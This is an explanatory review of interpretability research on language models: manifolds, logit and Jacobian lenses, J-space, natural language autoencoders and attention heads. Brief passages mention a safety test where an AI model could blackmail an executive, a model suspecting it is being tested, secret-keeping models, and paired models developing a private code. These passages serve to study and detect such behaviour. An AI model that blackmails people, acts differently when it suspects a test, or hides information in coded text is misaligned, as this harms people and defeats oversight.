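Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the character count using a dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of these respond to different stretches of the line, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65, and two or three are usually active at once. Later stretches are wider, much as people and animals distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones. Together, the ten features reproduce the curve closely, but with slight kinks.

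The count can be described as a set of discrete features, active at different strengths, in which case a boundary head works through many interactions between count features and width features. It can also be described as a position on a continuous curve, which the head twists. Gurnee and colleagues regard these as two descriptions of the same thing. They prefer the curve where they can find one, because using many separate features makes the explanation more complex, which they call a "complexity tax".

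None of their experiments distinguishes between the two readings. Removing or editing the six dimensions affects both the features and the curve, and both readings predict gradual changes because the features vary in strength. Dictionaries of different sizes produced similar stretches, so the division isn't arbitrary, although some features split according to line width.

Researchers could use the kinks as a test by moving activations onto either the smooth curve or the path through the ten features and checking which better preserves the model's predictions. The difference may be too small to detect, since probes for the count are typically off by about five characters. That imprecision also makes gaps like those between weekdays unlikely here.

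Other quantities divide less neatly into features. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found features for particular depths of nested brackets in Gemma 2 2B, but features for indentation and table rows mainly responded to the value zero. Bhalla and colleagues explain that a dictionary can represent a curve with a few entries that together span the space containing it, or with many entries that each cover a short stretch. They find that real dictionaries mix the two, which makes the curve hard to recognise from single entries. Changing one entry can also push an activation off the curve, which may be one reason steering with single features is unreliable.

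### Other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the count in open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters:

| Model | Best layer | $R^2$ of linear probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

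The stronger models have a clear, ordered curve, but it appears later than in Haiku and mostly needs three dimensions instead of six. Size alone doesn't explain the differences. Pythia 410M predicted 63.8% of newlines correctly, while the much larger GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7%, perhaps because of differences in training data.

In the three largest models, the curve makes one turn in about 155 positions, close to the line width. That match is weak evidence about the models, because the principal components of any smooth sequence tend to be waves that fit its length. T-Tech also didn't intervene on the activations.

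In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) removed the three dimensions that hold the curve in Llama 3.1 8B. This made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. They then trained a small set of added weights to bring the activations closer to a perfect helix, without training the model on its output. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks.

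Copying only the improved helix into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9. The same happened with month arithmetic. Training the circles raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying the improved circles into the original model raised it only to 37.3%. The model needs the helix to break lines well, but most of the improvement came from other changes during training.

The twist also appears in another model and task. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a set number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 attend to the target length, and their combined output grows as the sentence nears its end. In text with repeated strings of equal length, the heads' keys follow a curve for the target length, and their queries follow another for the current position. In two of the heads,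 the curves line up where the position equals the target, and the similarities show ringing. Probes built from the heads' outputs also respond near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells.

### How the curve forms in training

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, 2026) followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines in synthetic text. An ordered curve for the character count emerged fairly suddenly, at the same time as accurate line breaks. Removing the count's dimensions had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

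Chaudhari compares the change to escape from a saddle point, where the loss is nearly flat but slopes down in a few directions. Training can linger there until it finds one of them. The attention weights changed in only a few directions during the transition, as this account predicts. Starting from smaller weights delayed the transition.

All the lines in this experiment had the same width, so the model could learn a single stopping point without working out the width from earlier lines. The results are therefore evidence about how the counting curve forms, but not about how a model learns to twist it against a second curve.

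## Reading hidden states through the vocabulary

Finding the curve for a character count took a research project, and the result covers only that quantity. A much quicker way to inspect an activation is to apply the model's unembedding to vectors from the middle of the model as well as the end.

### The logit lens

This trick is called the *logit lens* (a logit is a token's score before the softmax), and *U-Space* (2026) credits it to a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, as a column of numbers, and $W_U$ for the unembedding, with one row per token:

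$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

These are the probabilities the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", so the model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can refer to its legs. In the middle layers, the logit lens shows "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

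The logit lens may miss the concept of a spider in earlier layers because it reads them in the wrong coordinates. Suppose the unembedding has the row (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "not", but a middle layer stores the concept along (0, 1). The lens will read the activation (0, 2) as "not". If later layers add the second coordinate to the first and set the second to zero, the final vector is (2, 0) and the model outputs "spider".

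The hidden state may also not contain the answer yet. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave three models month arithmetic problems and changed their activations one layer at a time. Moving the starting month's vector towards another month had the most effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. Moving the last position's vector towards a different answer had the most effect in the last third. In earlier layers, the last position probably holds little information about the answer for the unembedding to decode.

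### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic published in July, correct for the change of coordinates by measuring what the later layers do. Imagine adding a small vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. This changes the final vector at that position and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. For a small enough $\delta$, the change is nearly linear:

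$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx D_{t\to t'}\,\delta$$

The matrix $D_{t\to t'}$ is called a Jacobian. Each of its entries is a derivative, which gives the change in one final coordinate per unit of change in one middle coordinate. It differs from prompt to prompt, because attention patterns and active neurons differ, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each. With $D^{(p)}$ for the Jacobian on prompt $p$, the average is

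$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;t,\;t'\ge t}{\operatorname{average}}\; D^{(p)}_{t\to t'}$$

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, puts this one matrix in place of all the remaining layers:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

In the toy example, $J_\ell$ has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). It turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), which the unembedding correctly decodes as "spider". If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the J-lens would be the logit lens.

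The averaging matters because a direction can affect the output in two ways. It can make the model more likely to name a concept, and it can change whatever the current prompt calls for. Here are some invented effects of adding one unit of a "spider" direction:

| Change in score | Question about legs | Ghost story | List of pets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "spider" | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| "eight" | 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

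In the question about legs, the direction mostly promotes "eight". Averaged over the three prompts, only "spider" is left.

A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but the lens applies it to the whole activation, so its output isn't a forecast. It predicts the next token worse than the logit lens in most layers, but it is better at finding intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on six sets of prompts that each require a known, unspoken concept. It beat the logit lens on all six, though only modestly on two. In the Gemma example, it ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, well before the logit lens shows anything similar.

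They also tried the *tuned lens*, an older method that trains a linear map at each layer to match the model's final prediction. On a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model. Neel Nanda explains in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited, that a trained map picks up everything that tends to go with a concept by the last layer, including conclusions the model has yet to compute. The J-lens relies on a nudge that is too small to set off that further computation.

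Nanda thinks the J-lens outperforms the logit lens mostly because it takes later positions into account. For example, a model seems to retrieve "basketball" at the name "Michael Jordan", long before the word is relevant to its output. However, the later positions may not be much later. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the averaged matrix mathematically and conclude that it mainly captures a few concepts that might soon appear in the model's output.

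How much the correction helps depends on the model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) covers models that run the same layers repeatedly. One of them must avoid the word "ball", so it describes a boot striking "a sphere". Halfway through, the J-lens gives the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens shows punctuation fragments. In another model, Huginn, the logit lens already shows the right word, though weakly.

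### J-space

Multiplying $W_U$ by $J_\ell$ gives a matrix with one row per token. Each row, called the token's J-lens vector, is a direction in the residual stream, and its dot product with an activation gives the token's score, up to normalisation. Because there are far more of these vectors than the stream has dimensions, every activation is a weighted sum of them in infinitely many ways, so being such a sum doesn't distinguish one activation from another.

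Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time. They define *J-space* as the set of points

$$\sum_{i\in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

where the $v_i$ are J-lens vectors and $k$ is usually no more than 25. Take three vectors in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). With $k = 1$, J-space is three rays from the origin. The point (3, 1) is not on any of them, so it splits into its nearest point in J-space, (3, 0), and a remainder of (0, 1). With $k = 2$, the wedges between the rays cover the whole plane and there is never a remainder. The definition is only informative when $k$ is small, and the choice of $k$ is, as its authors say, somewhat arbitrary.

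### Swapping one word for another

A readable list of words could be a by-product that the model doesn't use, so most of the experiments are interventions. The usual intervention measures how much of each of two J-lens vectors an activation contains, then swaps the amounts. For example, if the vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (3, 1, 5) would become (1, 3, 5).

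Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "Soccer" when asked to think of a sport and then name it. Exchanging the vectors for soccer and rugby changed its answer to "Rugby". This is not very surprising, since these vectors are defined by what they make the model say. The results on two-step questions are more interesting. Sonnet completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to 6. On 50 such questions, the exchange produced the new correct answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

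Exchanging the intermediate words starts to work earlier than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of the model's layers. If the "spider" vector just contained some "8", both exchanges should start to work at the same depth. In Opus 4.5, the results of the steps in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 also reach the top of the J-lens in the order they are calculated, first 21, then 42, then 49.

Sonnet also seems to use these vectors for planning. After "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens shows "fight" at the start of the next line, and Sonnet ends that line with "the coming fight". Replacing the "fight" vector with the one for "light" changes the ending to "the morning light", so the planned rhyme also affects the word before it.

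To see whether J-space has a special role, Gurnee and colleagues also derived concept vectors without the lens, by averaging activations, and split each one into its J-space part and the remainder. They then exchanged each part separately:

| Share of trials in which the exchange worked | J-lens vectors | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, with J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the chosen item (new item in top five) | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
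| Two-step questions (new answer first) | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance in the first experiment and 10% to 15% in the second. When the remainder was blocked from changing the relevant J-space contents in later layers (last column), almost all of its effect disappeared.

### One content, many uses

The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in which the brain's specialised processors share a small store of information. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. A transformer also lacks the recurrent loops that the theory relies on. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the parallels and their limits in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. The theory is relevant to format because it suggests a shared code that one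 part of a model can write and many others can read.

If "France" is in such a code, the same swap should work whatever the model does with it next. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. The full test covered 16 operations on countries, months, animals and number words, and the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none with number words. The model may work with small numbers outside J-space, or it may store them in directions that don't match the number words. The second explanation would be unsurprising, since other models store numbers on helices.

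The weights also provide some evidence. In the layers where the J-lens works, the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but it does not similarly amplify the output directions of single neurons.

### The same information in two formats

In another experiment, Sonnet read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's hidden states. When asked for a famous author in that language, Sonnet named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens in both cases, but only the answer about the author depended on it.

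Line breaking shows the split more clearly. When Sonnet continued text with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and exchanging counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same exchange changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the exchange changed the answer from F to S. The pattern held across eleven passages. Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines by comparing positions on two curves. If Sonnet does something similar, it has the count in a form suited to measuring and converts it to a word-like form when it needs one to answer a question.

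The model can also change the word in J-space without changing the rest of its representation. While Sonnet copied a sentence about a painting, the J-lens showed "orange" if the model had been told to concentrate on citrus fruits, and "nine" followed by "seven" if it had been told to work out 3² − 2. Mentioning a topic had nearly as much effect as an instruction to concentrate on it, so this is weak evidence of deliberate control. When the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" appeared in J-space, but the output of a probe for Python code that ignored J-space hardly changed. Real Python code shifted the output of such probes by several standard deviations.

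Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed J-space more generally by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given text was essentially unchanged. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

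### Where J-space operates, and what lies outside it

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives mostly noise for the first 38% of the layers. From there to about 92%, it shows concepts that persist across tokens, and in the last few layers it shows the next token. The early noise could mean that those layers contain nothing word-like, or that an average over so many later layers is too crude to read the word-like content they do contain. Gurnee and colleagues leave this open.

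Within the middle band, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a position, where a vector counts as active if it improves the reconstruction more than a random direction would. Together they account for at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions explain, so most of what the model represents is outside J-space. Similarly, at most about 15% of sparse autoencoder features line up with a few J-lens vectors. The rest are mostly bookkeeping features, such as one for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

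Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than twenty-five separate ideas. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the J-lens at once across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the list was 80 words from one category, nearly all 80 appeared after the first few, including words the model had not reached yet. A single representation of the category, overlapping with the vectors of all its members, would explain this better than 80 separate entries.

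### Must a lens made of words find words?

Erik Hoel argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026) that the method is circular. The J-lens measures how much a small change in an activation shifts what the model will say, so its contents are bound to be reportable. Hoel adds that the upper boundary of the workspace was drawn after the fact, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and that someone else's early analysis of open models doesn't show Sonnet's three sharp blocks of layers. That is a good reason to treat 38% and 92% as measurements of one model. Gurnee and colleagues also say that the transitions are more gradual in some models and that sampling only 25 layers exaggerates their sharpness.

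The circularity objection holds for the lists, because the J-lens ranks the whole vocabulary for any vector, even a random one, and so can only return words. But the definition of the "ant" vector doesn't include the number six, and the exchange could have left the answer at 8 or produced nonsense. Nanda considered a simpler explanation, in which a general "Frenchness" combines with "capital city" to give Paris, without an intermediate step through France. If that were right, exchanging France and exchanging Paris should work about equally well in the same layers. In Sonnet they don't, although Nanda found that they sometimes do in Qwen 3.6 27B.

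The items in the middle layers still don't have to be words. When Sonnet answered a question in Chinese about the opposite of "small", the J-lens showed the English word "big", and replacing it with "long" changed the Chinese answer to "long". The item looks like a concept that English happens to label. In some of the middle layers, the perceptrons also amplify certain autoencoder features more than J-lens vectors, which suggests that the directions the model uses lie near the word vectors but not exactly on them.

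Nanda offers an explanation for why a model's internal direction for a word should be near its output direction at all. Many parts of the model have to read and write "basketball", so they need to use the same direction. Any direction would work, but all of these parts are sometimes involved in outputting the word, so training may gradually pull the shared direction towards the output one.

These items behave somewhat like discrete symbols. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and tracked the resulting activation through the layers. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed near the first country until the mixture reached a certain point, then switched abruptly to the second. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, the activations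 for individual sentences usually ended up near one country or the other. Hoel's objection doesn't apply to this measurement, because it used the full activation rather than the J-lens. By contrast, Llama 3's answers changed gradually with the mixtures of apples and bananas.

### Concepts without a token

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, which is the most serious limit that Gurnee and colleagues admit. In a test where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive, the lens shows the fragment "black", and for photosynthesis it shows "phot". The concepts it can find therefore depend on the tokeniser. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda and two colleagues found one that means "what does it mean" in the readout for ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that at first looks like prose. Suppressing it and three similar tokens made the model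 worse at working out the context. With an English vocabulary, the lens might miss the same representation because there is no single token for it.

One remedy, the *template lens*, builds the missing vectors by averaging the activations just before a word in passages written to lead up to it, then adjusting for how activations vary in general. It covers about 12,700 words. Swapping its vector for Tchaikovsky with its vector for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, while swapping the vectors for the first token of each name did not. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the final answer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes another method, which scores candidate phrases against an activation and checks that a different activation changes the ranking.

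A larger vocabulary wouldn't show how the concepts are related. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs, though the model may well store that too. Some lists also make no sense to a human reader, and nobody knows whether those are noise.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced *natural language autoencoders*, which describe an activation in whole sentences. One language model, the verbalizer, turns the activation $h$ into a description, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector $\hat h$. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to bring $\hat h$ close to $h$. The idea is the same as in a sparse autoencoder, with English text in place of the dictionary entries.

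According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the reconstructor is a copy of the original model, cut off after the layer in question. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned map adjusts the activation at the last token. Training was unstable at first, so both models start by learning from Claude's summaries of the text before each activation.

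This process produces sentences, but that is not evidence that the activation has a sentence-like format. A person can also describe a subway map in sentences, and a skilled enough illustrator could redraw the map from them.

Reconstruction provides a built-in check on accuracy, because $\hat h$ should be a poor approximation of $h$ if the description left out something important. But the two models train together and can develop a private code. Suppose the verbalizer writes "harbour" whenever a text is sarcastic, and the reconstructor learns to turn that word into the vector for sarcasm. The reconstruction would be excellent even though the description is false. Gurnee and colleagues tried to avoid this with an *oracle lens*, which uses a reconstructor that is fixed beforehand. The lens proposes short phrases and has to rebuild the activation from a sparse sum of their vectors. It explained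 31% of the (rescaled) variance in Haiku 4.5, considerably less than natural language autoencoders explain.

A better check is to ask about something the researchers know but the text doesn't state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Verbalizers built for the original models named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The usual objection to such results is *text inversion*, in which the verbalizer reconstructs the nearby text and comments on that. Here the verbalizer can't have copied the word, since it never appears in the text, but it might have guessed the word from the hints.

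Comparing two models helps with this because, if both read the same text, subtracting one model's activations from the other's should remove much of what the text alone contributes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) described the difference between the activations of a secret-keeping model and those of the original model, and recovered the secret word for most of the models.

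The J-lens and the autoencoders also partly agree. At about 800 positions in safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a J-lens score based on just two words, "fictional" and "simulation", separated positions where an autoencoder's description mentioned the model suspecting a test from those where it didn't, with a separation of 0.853 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In a second comparison, an automated investigator used one tool or the other to judge 18 claims about what Opus had represented in six transcripts. With the J-lens, it did about as well on four transcripts and clearly worse on two. One of those two involved the claim that Opus had taken an English-speaking user to be Russian before any obvious clue, and the J-lens showed no Russian words at that point. But the answer key came from the autoencoder study, so the J-lens would also have scored lower wherever the autoencoder was wrong.

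## Attention heads and relations between positions

Most of the evidence so far concerns the vector at a single position, but an attention head scores pairs of positions. These scores might only determine where information moves, or they might track a relation in the text, such as which person owns which object. Mallory and Shea would count the second case as structural representation if the head computes with the relation. The heads that compare a character count with a line width are a good example, but most relations in language don't involve quantities that can be laid out along a curve.

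### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head's four weight matrices act only in two pairs, so two products describe everything it does. One is the query-key matrix $M = W_Q W_K^{\top}$, which gives the bilinear score $x_i M x_j^{\top}$ met earlier. The other is the output-value map, $N = W_V W_O$. With $a_{ij}$ for the attention weights, the head adds

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, x_j N$$

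So $M$ decides where the head looks and $N$ decides what it copies, leaving aside normalisation and rotary embeddings.

The score can be written as a sum of terms, each the product of one number read from each vector. The rank of $M$ is the smallest number of terms needed, and it can't exceed the length of a key. If the rank is one, every querying position must order the earlier positions in the same way or in exact reverse, so the head can't pick out many different partners, such as when matching ten people with ten different drinks. A rank of two is enough for rough matching, because points spread around a circle each have their largest dot product with themselves.

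The attended token alone determines what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues found that this can cause errors in one-layer models. Suppose a head helps to complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". At both "in" and "at", it attends to "keep", and the output-value map raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay", so the head also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The querying token can change only how much the head copies from "keep", so this looks like routing so far.

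### How an induction head works

Heads in different layers can do more in combination than separately. For example, if a text contains the tokens A, B, C and then A again, an *induction head* predicts that B will come next, because B followed the earlier A.

To see how, give the residual stream two halves. The first half holds the current token, with a separate perpendicular direction for each token, and the second half starts out empty. A head in the first layer always attends to the previous position and copies the token there into the second half, as a mark. A head in the second layer then compares the *first* half of the querying vector with the *second* half of each attended vector, and multiplies the result by 10:

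| Position | Token | Mark left by the first head | Score from the last A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | 10 |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | 0 |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | 0 |

Ignoring the division by the square root, softmax gives 99.99% of the weight to position 2. The output-value map copies B, the token at that position, and the unembedding turns it into a prediction.

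The second head can't find B by itself, since nothing in B's embedding connects it with A. Elhage and colleagues call this *K-composition*, because the first head's output changes the keys that the second head uses. In Q-composition it changes the queries, and in V-composition it changes what the second head copies. Among their small models, which had no perceptrons, only those with at least two layers formed induction heads. A corrected version of one of their diagrams shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

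An induction head detects when the current token is the same as the one before the attended position, whatever that token is. To test whether induction heads instead rely on a long list of memorised pairs, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still found the right places, although no statistics about which words go together could have helped them. The weights also provide evidence of matching, because for every induction head, the matrix that compares tokens through the first head's marks has mostly positive eigenvalues. This roughly means that each token raises the score of copies of itself. The evidence is strong but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some tokens.

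### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers once hoped that attention would give a simple list of the words responsible for a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on recurrent networks with a single attention layer.

The first test compared how attention weights and other measures of importance rank words, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention in a recurrent network had a correlation of 0.37 with a gradient-based measure of how a tiny change to each word would change the prediction. Its correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.30. In a simpler network that didn't mix the words before attention, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. The difference makes sense because by the time a recurrent network computes attention, each word's vector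 already contains information about its neighbours.

Jain and Wallace's second test changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste". They found very different weights that emphasized words like "was" but gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling that review's weights typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. They argued that if such different weights lead to the same result, neither set can be the reason for it.

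In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the first test but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had substituted new attention weights separately for each text, whereas the network computes its weights using parameters trained together with the rest of the model. An average review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so we would expect other weights to produce the same number. Some of the tasks also didn't need attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered the score for classifying news stories only from 0.964 to 0.960.

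They then trained whole networks to make similar predictions with attention as different as possible, and tested whether the resulting weights were any good. The test used a simple model that processes each word separately and combines the results according to weights from elsewhere. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
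|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the alternative weights were much less useful than the ordinary ones. So attention weights weren't arbitrary, but this doesn't show that they explain a prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone should use attention to find out which inputs mattered when other methods exist for that purpose.

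Attention patterns and gradients can both fail to show why an induction head attends to a position. In the sequence A B … A, the pattern correctly shows that the last A attends to B, but not that it does so because B follows an earlier A. Someone who looked only at the pattern would wrongly conclude that the first A played no part. Elhage and colleagues point out that gradients can miss this too. The effect of a small change in a score is proportional to $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the attention weight, and this is almost zero when $a$ is 99.99%. To find out why a head attends to a position, researchers have to break its attention score into components.

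### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this with sparse autoencoders. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features with strengths $f$ and directions $d$, plus an error, then multiplying out the score gives one term for every pair:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a M d_b^{\top} + \text{terms with errors and constants}$$

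Each term measures how much feature $a$ at the querying position and feature $b$ at the attended position together raise or lower the score. Sorting the terms by size gives a readable list.

Anthropic developed the method to fill a gap in its earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The earlier analysis could show only that the model copied "Sally" from the first mention. The new method shows that the heads involved attend to any name and, more specifically, to the name of an aunt or uncle. An earlier group of heads puts that information at "Sally" by matching first names with a title just before them. This is an induction head that matches kinds of word instead of exact tokens.

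To test the account, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from the relevant heads' query-key comparisons. Haiku then stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required changing between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. When some heads stopped attending to "Sally", heads in later layers began to do so. When the researchers froze the later heads' attention patterns, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

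The example from Kamath and colleagues most relevant to relations is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. At the colour word, one group of heads, the *concordance heads*, attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another group, the *discordance heads*, attends to it when the colour doesn't. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while pairing it with "red" does the opposite. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model recalls the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question, as one would expect it to.

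Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, only in the heads' input at the querying position, moved attention from one group to the other and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Changing the output of even one such head could flip the answer. The same heads seem to check sums. Given 18 + 5 = 23, they compare a feature for numbers separated by 5 with the 5 in the question, again without clear evidence that the model computes the sum first.

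A head that responds to whether "banana" and "yellow" fit together must be using a relation between them, because neither word is right or wrong by itself. The relation may still be fairly shallow, since a head could store which colours go with which fruits as separate pairs. The experiment does not test colours and objects that the model has never seen together.

The method also has limitations. It explains one score at a time, but softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of the other positions, so a head may attend to one token mainly because all the others had low scores. Any errors the autoencoder introduces also carry over into the list of pairs.

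### Looking at heads on ordinary text

A head that Kamath and colleagues study on one prompt may behave differently on another. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for browsing a head's behaviour over a wide range of text, which also makes feature pairs available for any two tokens. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that the tool covered more than 36,000 heads in 37 models by June 2026.

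Some heads are looser versions of the induction head. In a poem, one head in the Haiku model attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest pair of features links a sound at the end of the current line with a line break after a similar sound. The output-value map then copies the line break, so the complex part of the head's computation is selecting which position to attend to.

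One of the heads that measure line width does three unrelated jobs. It attends from one line break to the previous one, from the end of a split word to its beginning ("ability" to "interpret"), and from the last three digits of a year to the 1 in front of them. It does the last job strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, a limit that had not been visible in the attention patterns or the feature pairs. A head that picks answers to multiple-choice questions seems to do one very general job, finding content that the model has already marked as relevant. Its key matrix brings many such marks close together, although they are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream.

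Another head responds to things that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all were in one country, when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city.

In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a slightly positive average cosine similarity of 0.17. This head's matrices make the similarity negative. After subtracting the averages, the similarity between the country's query and its own cities' keys is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere. The head's preference therefore doesn't simply come from the residual stream, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if attention worked by finding similar vectors or short distances.

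The head's attention pattern is less clear on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". The two words have no obvious connection, but the head was relating the information carried at their positions. An earlier head had copied Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, while replacing it with each of 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27.

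The single head may also be the wrong unit to study. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary of 100,000 attention features on an 18-layer model and let each feature use a mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the dictionary needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They also found preliminary signs that where information moves is linked to what moves, a link that treating $M$ and $N$ separately would miss. Luger and colleagues also suspect that attention features are spread across heads, but say they still have no confirmed example in a real language model.

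### Who has what

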